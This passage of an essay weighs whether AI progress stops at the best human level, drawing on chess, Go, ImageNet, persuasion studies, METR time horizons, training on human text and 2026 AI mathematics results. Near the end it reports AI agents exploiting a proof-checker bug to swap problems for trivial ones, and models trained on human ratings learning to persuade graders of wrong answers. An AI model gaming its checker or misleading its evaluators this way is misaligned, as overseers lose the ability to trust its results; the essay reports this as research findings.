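Hands are another example. The founder of the Chinese company Linkerbot said in July 2026 that a robot hand is 100 times harder to make than a humanoid robot, according to 곽's *휴머노이드, 춤 추는 시대 끝났다…‘몸체 100배 난도’ 글로벌 손의 전쟁* (2026). He said a hand has to move ten times as precisely as other parts of the body, in about a tenth of the space. He has some reason to stress the difficulty because he sells robot hands, but others in the industry agree. Realtid's *Trots bakåtvolter och kung fu* (2026) quotes the founder of the robot maker Unitree saying that robots often fail in the last few centimetres or millimetres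 of a movement. Another company's representative said that a robot hand needs 10,000 attempts on average to learn a skill such as picking up an egg without breaking it. Software is also part of the problem, because robots still can't carry their skills over to new tasks as people do, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026).

These failures are good evidence that engineers don't always overtake biology, at least not within decades of trying. But there is little evidence here of a ceiling at the biological level, because robot hands are still well below human hands and improving, rather than stalled at the human level.

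A more serious difference is that language models learn largely from what people have written, whereas no aircraft learned to fly from recordings of birds. An aircraft that had might have picked up the birds' habits along with their skill, and flown no faster than they do. Language models could likewise inherit human limits, even though their chips don't have the limits of neurons. The examples of wings and wheels can't rule this out, because they concern only what machines are made of.

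Wings, wheels and solar cells undermine the assumption that a machine's ceiling will be the same as biology's. The two have seldom matched except where physics limits both, as in detecting single photons. But these examples don't show where AI's ceiling is, because the differences in performance don't carry over to intelligence. Solar panels store about ten times as much of the year's sunlight as crops do, while a jumbo jet uses more than three times as much energy per kilogram as an albatross.

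## What happened where machines reached the best human level

AI's own record is more direct evidence about a human ceiling than aircraft or solar panels are. Machines have already passed the best people at several tasks. If the best human level were a ceiling, machines' gains on those tasks should have shrunk as they approached it and then stopped.

### Google DeepMind's assumption

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a plan for making advanced AI safe, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). One of its five core assumptions is that there is "no human ceiling", meaning that AI won't stop improving at a task once it equals the most capable human. The paper supports this with three claims:

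1. AI is already superhuman at several tasks. The examples include chess, Go, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence.
2. AI systems are becoming more general, so they should become superhuman at more tasks.
3. The researchers looked for a principled reason why AI would stop at the level of the best people, and they found none.

The examples of superhuman performance prove that the best human level isn't a ceiling for every task, but it could still be a ceiling for some. The trend towards general systems doesn't settle whether it is, because a system can be general without being outstanding at anything. Shah and colleagues accept that the general systems of the time performed well below human experts on many tasks.

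They call their evidence for the third claim "somewhat anecdotal". They don't describe their unsuccessful search, so readers can't tell whether it was thorough enough to be convincing. They add that many superhuman systems work quite differently from people, so human limits need not apply to AI, and that more computing power has reliably produced more capable AI. One possible reason of the kind they were looking for is Genewein and colleagues' abstraction barrier.

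Samuel Albanie, who worked mainly on the paper's assumptions, discussed them on the podcast AXRP in Filan's *45 - Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025). He found it useful to ask what evidence supported each assumption and when the team should abandon it. He and Filan spent only a sentence or two on the ceiling, then turned to what counts as human level. The plan covers AI that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and Filan objected that anyone who learns the basics of juggling is already better than 99 per cent of people. Albanie replied, as Morris and colleagues had, that only people with the skill count. He suggested that for juggling this might mean those who can manage three balls.

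A planning assumption needs less support than a forecast. If Google DeepMind is wrong to assume there is no ceiling, it will have prepared for systems that never arrive, whereas wrongly assuming a ceiling could leave its staff supervising AI whose work they couldn't check.

### Chess

Shah and colleagues compare the best chess program of 2024, with an Elo rating of 3643, with Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014, the highest rating any human has reached. If D is the difference between two ratings, the stronger player's expected score per game is

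E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is 761, which gives odds of about 80 to 1 and an expected score of 98.8 per cent. A draw counts as half a point, so the expected score can be higher than the share of games the program wins. It could score 98.8 per cent by winning 976 of 1,000 games and drawing the other 24.

The two ratings come from different pools, because programs' ratings are based mostly on games against other programs and Carlsen's on games against people. Elo predicts results from rating differences within a pool, so adding 400 points to every program's rating would change no prediction about games between programs but would make them all look stronger compared with people. If the programs' ratings were 400 points too high, the expected score against Carlsen would fall to about 89 per cent. The two players would be equal if those ratings were 761 points too high.

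Following one list of programs over time is a safer way to tell whether progress stopped. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses the ratings of the Swedish Chess Computer Association. In 2006 a program called Rybka became the first to pass the human record. Its rating of 2902 is higher than any human's before or since. By July 2020 the best program on the list had reached 3558, which is 656 points higher, and it would be expected to score about 98 per cent against Rybka.

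That is a gain of about 47 points a year. In the 49 years before 2006, the best programs gained about 43 points a year, starting from about 800, a beginner's rating. The 800 figure comes from an unsourced graph by Hans Moravec, so the earlier rate is rough, but there is no sign of a slowdown at the human record.

AI Impacts thinks the human record is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, since top players learn from them. Carlsen has called the program AlphaZero his hero.

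### Crossing the human range

AI Impacts has also measured how long machines took to get from a human beginner's level to the level of the best people at other tasks. These include Go (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*), English draughts (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*), the fast strategy video game StarCraft (Korzekwa 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*), and ImageNet, a test of naming what is in a photograph (AI Impacts 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*).

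| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | 656 more rating points by 2020 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 | A much stronger version within months |
| English draughts | About 1956 to 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 | Perfect play in 2007 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 | No end in sight by 2020 |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Slower gains up to 2020 |

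Machines took decades to get from beginner to champion in board games, so the human range can be wide even for a machine. But they kept improving after they reached the top of that range. In May 2017 the Go program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. By October a new version had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100, a lead of about 360 Elo points. These results measure ordinary play, and a program this strong can still lose to an unusual attack, as KataGo did.

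Draughts does have a ceiling, because a program that plays perfectly can't be beaten. The rules of the game set that ceiling, and it was above the level of the best people. After passing the human champions, programs improved for another 13 years before they reached perfect play.

The StarCraft result is weaker evidence. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a professional who was apparently 13th in that year's championship circuit, 5–0, so the match didn't show that the program was better than the best player. Korzekwa adds that the comparison depends on whether the program is allowed to give commands faster than a person can.

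For some tasks, there is no usable record of how long AI took to go from average human performance to the best. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project inspired by AI Impacts' question, set out to measure these times but changed course. One reason was that researchers had tested some programs only against experts, which left no way to tell when those programs passed the average person.

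### When the test runs out

ImageNet looks like a counterexample, because progress slowed after machines passed the human level. A system gets five guesses at what each picture shows and makes an error if none is right. When five of AI Impacts' researchers and friends tried it, their median error rate was 19 per cent. An annotator who had studied the categories was wrong 5.1 per cent of the time. The best system's error rate fell from 15.3 per cent in 2012 to 4.5 per cent in 2015.

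The error rate fell by 10.8 percentage points in those three years. After that it could fall by at most 4.5 more, because it can't go below zero. A graph of accuracy therefore had to flatten just above the human level, however good the systems became. *Performance trends in ai* (srconstantin, 2017) first claimed that progress in image recognition was slowing down, then withdrew the claim. On a logarithmic scale, where halving the error rate always counts as the same amount of progress, improvement was roughly steady from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012. These data cover only the first year after machines passed the annotator, so they don't rule out a real slowdown later.

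Errors in the answer key can also keep a test from measuring further progress. ImageNet's labels came from people, who make mistakes. If 3 per cent of a test's labels were wrong, a system that identified every picture correctly would score about 97 per cent, and it could score higher only by reproducing the labellers' mistakes.

This is a particular problem in medicine, where researchers often treat experts' opinions as the correct answers. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* describes programs that look for a common cause of blindness in photographs of the back of the eye. Researchers usually grade each program, and each individual doctor, against the pooled opinion of several experts. A program can therefore beat single doctors by agreeing more closely with the group. But if it correctly spotted disease that the whole group had missed, the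 test would count this as an error. To detect that kind of improvement, researchers would need a different standard, such as which patients later lost their sight.

Progress on this task was also slow near the human level. A group of 14 eye doctors missed 18 per cent of cases on average and gave false alarms for 5 per cent of healthy eyes. The first program, in 1996, missed about 12 per cent and gave false alarms for 16.5 per cent. For the next two decades, no program beat the doctors on both measures. In 2016 one from Google missed 2.5 per cent and gave false alarms for 6.6 per cent, which was as good as or slightly better than the eight doctors who judged the same images. Johnson says this progress took about ten years, but the two programs are twenty years apart. Someone looking at the results in 2010 could easily have mistaken the slow progress for a ceiling.

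In chess, the rules decide who won, and in protein folding, laboratory experiments supply the answers. In both cases, the test will show if a machine is right, which it can be even when every expert is wrong.

Even a test with an objective answer key can be too easy to distinguish a strong system from a much stronger one. OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024, ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, the leading programming contest for university teams, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder. Twelve is the highest possible score, so a much better system would have scored the same, whereas unsolved problems in mathematics have no such maximum.

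### Beating champions by saying more

Persuasion has no answer key, but researchers can measure how far people change their minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 participants for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

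Compared with the control group, ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points, more than the estimated effect of any individual human persuader.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, while the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence.

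Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters improved by only one point, which could have been chance, and remained 4.1 points behind. The AI had been writing 294 words a message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write messages of roughly human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

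The AI's advantage apparently came from supplying more information. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. Once the researchers allowed for the number of claims, they found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims.

In Bostrom's terms, this looks more like superhuman speed than superhuman quality. Anyone who expects a human ceiling on quality could cite the tie at human speed, but that is a single comparison, made with models from 2025 and early 2026. There would be evidence of a ceiling only if later models also failed to do better under the same restrictions. The AI also had to work within limits that came naturally to the human debaters.

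The audience may also limit how persuasive an AI can be. The AI's lead was 8.7 points among participants who began with fairly low agreement and 3.7 among those who began with fairly high agreement, perhaps because people who already agree have less room to move. Most of the AI's effect wore off. In the first three experiments, it had fallen to 1.9 points after a median of ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

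### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures progress across many tasks, mostly in software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, when *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

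There is no sign here of progress stopping at the human level. But METR's scale has no point that marks the best human, because a horizon measures how long a task would take a skilled person. An expert could probably finish a 27-hour task too, given 27 hours. A model with a longer horizon can do more of what experts do, but it may not do any of it better.

METR's earlier set of tasks was also becoming too easy to measure the best models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours because there were too few hard tasks. A month later Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours, at the upper edge of what METR could measure, according to Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. If METR hadn't added longer tasks, its measurements would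 soon have levelled off even if the models had kept improving.

### Tasks that are hard to score

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models were still below the human level on these tasks, so the results don't show whether progress would stop once they reached it.

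Results from ordinary work are also lower than METR's main figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its AI agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

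A 50 per cent horizon based on those tasks would be around three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests like METR's exaggerate what AI can do because they favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. That seems right about the level of capability, though the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, so the lower figure isn't evidence of a plateau.

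The whole record of machines passing people is skewed towards clear-cut tasks in the same way. A computer can check each result in chess or programming, so developers can train AI on these tasks by trial and error, and researchers can easily measure how well it does. Machines therefore tend to pass people first on the tasks where they can practise most and where researchers are most likely to notice.

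Looking only at tasks where AI has overtaken people introduces a further bias, because it leaves out any task on which AI came close to the best people and then got stuck. A fairer test would choose the tasks in advance, including some with no automatic score, and count those on which AI stalled near the human level. AI Impacts' studies come closer to this than a list of famous victories does, but most of them still concern games.

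The games are strong evidence that machines can go well past the best people when a rule or an experiment determines success. They are much weaker evidence about tasks where a machine has little to learn from except people's examples and opinions.

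## Whether learning from humans holds AI to the human level

Besides learning from human text, language models usually get further training on people's examples and ratings. There are three arguments that this dependence on people will hold AI to the human level:

1. A system that imitates people can't do better than the people it imitates.
2. Developers will run out of human text to train on.
3. People can't grade work that is beyond their own understanding.

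### Imitating many people at once

The imitation argument has an exact form, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove before showing a way around it. Suppose k experts all face the same situations, and expert i chooses action y with probability fᵢ(y). A model that fits their choices perfectly learns the average of those probabilities:

f(y) = [f₁(y) + f₂(y) + … + fₖ(y)] / k

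If the model draws its actions at random from this average, it does exactly as well as someone who copies a randomly chosen expert each time. Its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

A model trained on human choices doesn't have to reproduce them in the same proportions. Language models have a setting called temperature, τ, which replaces each option's probability p with one proportional to p^(1/τ). At a temperature of 1 nothing changes, and near 0 the model almost always picks the likeliest option. Suppose that 60 per cent of players find the best move in some chess position and the others divide evenly among four blunders. A model that imitates them perfectly finds the best move 60 per cent of the time. Lowering its temperature to 0.5 raises that to 90 per cent, and lowering it to 0.25 raises it to more than 99 per cent, because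 the model increasingly favours the majority's choice.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on human games from the chess website Lichess. They trained one model only on players rated up to 1,000 and another on those rated up to 1,300. The models were given only lists of moves, without the rules or a view of the board. At a temperature close to zero, both played at a rating of about 1,500. A player with a 500-point lead should score about 95 per cent against the weaker player, so the first model was far better than anyone it had learned from. Most of the gain came from a few positions, presumably those where a weak player is likely to blunder.

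A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, didn't play above that level. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player is roughly a 1,500-rated player who makes random slips, but that more than random slips separates a 1,500-rated player from a 2,000-rated one. Better players' choices were also less varied, so a vote had less to correct. A vote can remove errors that differ from person to person, but it repeats mistakes that most players make and can't supply a move that hardly anyone would consider. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

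*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two more ways a model can outperform the sources it learns from. It can know more than any one of them by learning chemistry from chemists and law from lawyers. It can also combine what different sources know, such as how a drug affects an enzyme and what that enzyme does in a disease. The paper's framework doesn't cover the discovery of skills that none of the sources has, which is the case that matters most for a ceiling.

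In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky objects to describing language models as imitators, arguing that predicting what someone will write can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list chose the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes, which is very hard for large numbers. The results section of a scientific paper is similar, because the scientists wrote down what they had observed and the model has to predict it.

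So training on human text keeps rewarding improvement after a model equals the people who wrote it. This removes one reason to expect a ceiling, but as commenters on the post objected, it doesn't show that a model will improve. The best possible score on a task is a poor guide to how far a particular network will get, and nobody can perfectly predict what they will see next either.

A model may also understand more than its writing shows. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress playing someone who makes mistakes, who has to work out which mistakes her character would make. A model that predicted a mediocre essay perfectly would continue it with equally mediocre writing, so developers need some other method to get its best work.

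### When the text runs out

In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the stock of usable public text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Meta's Llama 3 models had already trained on about a twentieth of that stock. If training sets tripled each year, developers would use up the rest in less than three years, and people write new text far too slowly to keep up.

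If text ran out, progress from training on it would stop at whatever level AI had reached. That level need not be the human one, because the amount of text in the world has no obvious connection to how capable one person is.

Models can write more text to train on, but Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained over and over on their predecessors' output got worse, because each generation lost some of the rarer material. Genewein and colleagues think the outcome may be different if something improves the output first. For example, a model can attempt a problem many times, or spend longer than usual on it, and developers can keep only the good results. The next model trains on those results and learns to produce similar ones in a single attempt.

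AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017, learned in this way from the rules alone. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first studied human games, whereas AlphaGo Zero started by playing at random against itself. Before each move, it used its neural network to search through possible continuations, which led to a better choice than the network could make alone. It then trained the network to make that choice without searching and to predict the winner. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the 2016 version 100–0.

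DeepMind's researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, was beating it within a day of training. At least in Go, learning from people did hold a program back.

Simulators can supply experience in other fields. Genewein and colleagues cite DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which learned from a huge number of automatically generated tasks. More computing power produces more such data, so they expect the shortage of text to slow progress rather than block it. That seems right where a simulator is accurate or a rule defines success.

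### Learning from answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, unlike in most writing, a computer can often check whether the result is correct. Developers can then train a model with reinforcement learning, which makes the reasoning in its successful attempts more likely, without showing it any solutions. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason this way without human examples to copy. Its accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

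Researchers spent much of 2025 arguing over whether this training adds abilities or only brings out those of the base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared the two in April by allowing many attempts at each problem. A model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt will succeed at least once in k attempts with probability

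1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given dozens or hundreds of attempts. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 5 per cent of the time, and training might raise one rate to 90 per cent but cut the other to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt then rises from 5 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only one. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models more reliable without enlarging the set of problems they could solve.

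Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied a month later that such training had been too short. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of problems, and it then solved some puzzles that its base model had failed every time. Researchers at Microsoft added that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, so counting right answers overstates the base model's ability.

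By 2026 reinforcement learning on generated problems had a major role in training, according to Genewein and colleagues, and models were proving theorems that nobody had proved before. Outsiders can't compare those models with their base versions, so they can't tell which stage of training produced this ability. Either answer counts against a human ceiling. If reinforcement learning added the ability, models can learn things that human text doesn't contain. If the base model already had it, predicting human text was enough for a model to surpass the people who wrote that text.

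### The abstraction barrier

Someone who accepts all this could still say that AI only rearranges ideas that people gave it. Genewein and colleagues credit this hypothesis, the abstraction barrier, to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. It goes back to his paper *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026).

Lerchner starts from the fact that the physical world is continuous, while computers work on symbols. Someone has to divide the world into a finite set of meaningful states before there is anything to compute, and he argues that only an agent with experiences can do so. People did this over thousands of years by forming concepts such as force and cause and testing them against what they saw. A language model receives the finished concepts in its training text. It can recombine them very quickly and with a vast memory, but on this view it cannot form a new one from raw data.

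Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with scientific knowledge only from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to build on. If they are right, current models could be progressing fast because they are mastering what people already know, and their progress might slow sharply at the edge of human knowledge. To go further, AI might have to form concepts from sensor data and test them in the physical world, which can happen only as fast as the experiments can be run.

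They present the barrier as an open question. Even if it held each system at the human level, they think large groups of copies might still far exceed that level. They cite an estimate that the number of copies could grow about 25-fold a year, which would turn a thousand copies into about 625,000 in two years.

The thought experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody in Newton's day worked out general relativity either. Einstein's theory came 228 years after Newton's *Principia*, and the physicists in between had instruments and new observations. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested a fairer test, which is to train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it finds general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. A model that failed would fall short of Einstein's level, a much higher standard than the human median.

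Lerchner's paper is about consciousness and doesn't extend its argument to a limit on capability. Its abstract, reproduced in the forum post *The Abstraction Fallacy*, concludes that manipulating symbols can't produce experience. He adds that the argument doesn't depend on biology, so an artificial system with the right physical make-up might be conscious. Someone could accept all of this and still expect an unconscious system to find categories that predict the world better than ours do. To establish a limit on capability, the argument also needs the premise that useful new concepts can come only from experience, which is the premise most in need of evidence.

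Chess gives some evidence that AI can go beyond human concepts. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess without human games. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes how Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its network for concepts beyond human chess knowledge, then taught some of them to grandmasters. A critic could answer that people had already done the hard part by giving the program the squares, pieces and rules as symbols. Chess therefore shows that a program can form new concepts in a domain that people have already divided into symbols.

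### New concepts or fast recombination

Mathematics is a harder test than chess because the best mathematicians had worked on some of its problems for generations. In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model, running as thousands of agents, solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. The model proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In December another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the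 model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly.

These were part of a much larger wave. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a year was four. For a rough comparison with older data, AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* put the half-life of a notable conjecture at about 100 years, which implies that about one problem in 300 should be resolved in any six months. At that rate, usually none of the 100 would be resolved in that time.

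djbinder found that among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found nearly the same share in the papers that OpenAI released on 6 October, where 78 of 372 results were counterexamples. The rest mostly proved or disproved general statements. If AI were only searching faster than people, one might expect most of its results to be counterexamples, since a long enough search can sometimes find one. But a counterexample can take new ideas too, as the exotic spheres presumably did, so the share is only a crude measure of originality.

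Mathematicians differ on how original AI's work is. In February 2026, Fields medallist Martin Hairer said he had not seen a plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea or concept, according to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). Much of the later work does look like recombination. GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk* reports that many of the October proofs connected ideas from distant fields, drawing on more knowledge than one person could hold. Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found that the model had used a favourite trick of his, from a paper he wrote with Sabine Braun, in two problems that seemed to him completely unrelated. He was stunned, and called the solutions deeply creative.

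Another October paper proved part of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about how the prime numbers are spread out. Leech and colleagues explain that the paper contains a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers of a certain kind, but that its stated contribution is to make two existing methods work together. Specialists had not expected anyone to get nearly this far without proving the whole hypothesis. So an AI can surprise specialists by combining methods they already know.

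On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the whole Riemann hypothesis. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he says that he found the right starting point by combining two ideas in a simpler setting, and that Claude then went far beyond him. The proof needs a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and he found it especially startling that Claude proposed using about √X of them for a sum of length X. He also describes the proof as a descendant of an older argument by Stepanov. Alpöge works for the company that made Claude, so his praise should be discounted somewhat, but his account of who did what is unusually specific. From that account, the proof appears to add a real new idea to a human tradition, as most good human mathematics does.

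Other people's ability to use an idea is a better sign that it is new than their first impression of it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. Within a week, human researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the clever new ideas in the October papers could do all sorts of new things with them.

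The sharpest criticism from mathematicians is about the purpose of the results. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) posted a declaration that he and 24 other Fields medallists had signed. The signatories accept that language models can solve major problems in many fields. They object that solving problems is only a stand-in for understanding, and that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate new methods or credit earlier work. They also write of ideas "conceived" by AI, which suggests they think it can do more than rearrange existing ideas. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), that what counts as understanding has changed before. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no single mathematician can fully absorb.

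These results test less well whether AI can find the definitions that make a proof short. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) suggests that this is often the hard part. He says that his second-best theorem was shockingly easy to prove once he had the preliminaries right. People chose the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its model, and had already stated them in terms that people understand. The model solved about one in eleven at least in part, mostly from a single prompt. That is far beyond any human, but there is little evidence yet on whether AI can pose questions or invent definitions that mathematicians will still use in 50 years.

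The abstraction barrier therefore holds only in a narrower form. Mathematics begins with symbols, so it can't test whether AI can form concepts from raw sensor data. But any weakness there did not stop AI from surpassing the best people at proving theorems. If AI did this only by recombination, then recombination can go far beyond the human level.

### Work that nobody can mark

Mathematics is also the field where developers depend least on human judgement. Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three of its papers the next day over an error, and *New Math from OpenAI* notes that they came from a group without Lean proofs.

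Some problems are very hard to solve even though a computer can easily check the answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project collects unsolved problems for which a program could check any proposed solution. One asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. Finding such a grid is extremely hard, but a computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in moments. A developer can reward a model for solving problems like this without knowing how to solve them.

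There is no program that can check whether a business strategy, a legal argument or a novel is good. Developers usually ask people to compare two of a model's answers, train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and then reward the first model for answers that the second rates highly. If people can't tell which answer is better, the reward no longer favours better answers, and it may even favour answers that only look better.

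In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on feedback of this kind and gave people a few minutes to judge the answers. The models got better at convincing people without getting better at the tasks. After the training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming.

This is the strongest of the three arguments, but it sets the limit at what people can recognise, which is usually higher than what they can do. Many readers can tell a great novel from a good one but couldn't write either. The graders can also be the best experts in the field, with as much time and AI help as they need. However, checking work isn't always easier than doing it. Many of the October papers run to more than 100 pages, and mathematicians will probably need years to work out exactly what is new in them, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims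 to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*.

A model can sometimes outperform the grader it learns from. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, their best method brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5, far above the weaker model. GPT-4 apparently already had much of the ability and only needed to learn what the task was. But the method worked poorly for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, which is the kind of judgement at issue here.

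Automatic grading has its own weaknesses. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which AI agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread to other agents, although some objected. More capable agents are more likely to find such flaws, and a grader that rewards cheating will stop producing real improvement. Genewein and colleagues say that how to design a general test that still works above the human level is an unsolved problem.

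Some work can eventually be checked against real-world results, such as whether a forecast comes true or a treatment helps patients. These results don't depend on human judgement, but they can take years to arrive, and a model needs a great many of them to learn much. Mathematical taste may take the longest to check. The Fields medallists point out that some ideas become tools for everyone only after decades or centuries. A model that proposed such an idea today could not be rewarded for it automatically, and its human graders might well prefer something more familiar.

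## Limits that humans and machines may share

Some limits on human thinking may come from the nature of thinking in general or from the problems themselves, rather than from the brain. These limits would also apply to an AI, even one that learned nothing from people, and neither better chips nor better training data would raise them.

### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, calls people "universal explainers". He means that they can understand anything that has an explanation, so no machine could have an idea that was beyond them in principle. His argument has four steps:

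1. A general-purpose computer can emulate anything that physical objects do, given enough time and memory. In an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch describes this as a deep property of the laws of physics.
2. The brain is itself a general-purpose computer.
3. Thinking is a form of computation. As Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, human brains can therefore think anything that an AI can, unless they lack the speed or the memory.
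4. Technology can supply both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

Roger Penrose would reject the first step of this argument because he believes the brain does things that no algorithm can. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) also dispute that step in *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

Others accept that the brain is a computer but think it may lack some special part. The astronomer Martin Rees suggests that aliens might understand something beyond quantum mechanics that people can't, much as people understand things apes can't. In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch replies that any part of a brain affects the rest only through electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device that computed which signals to send could do the same job, so people could add the missing part.

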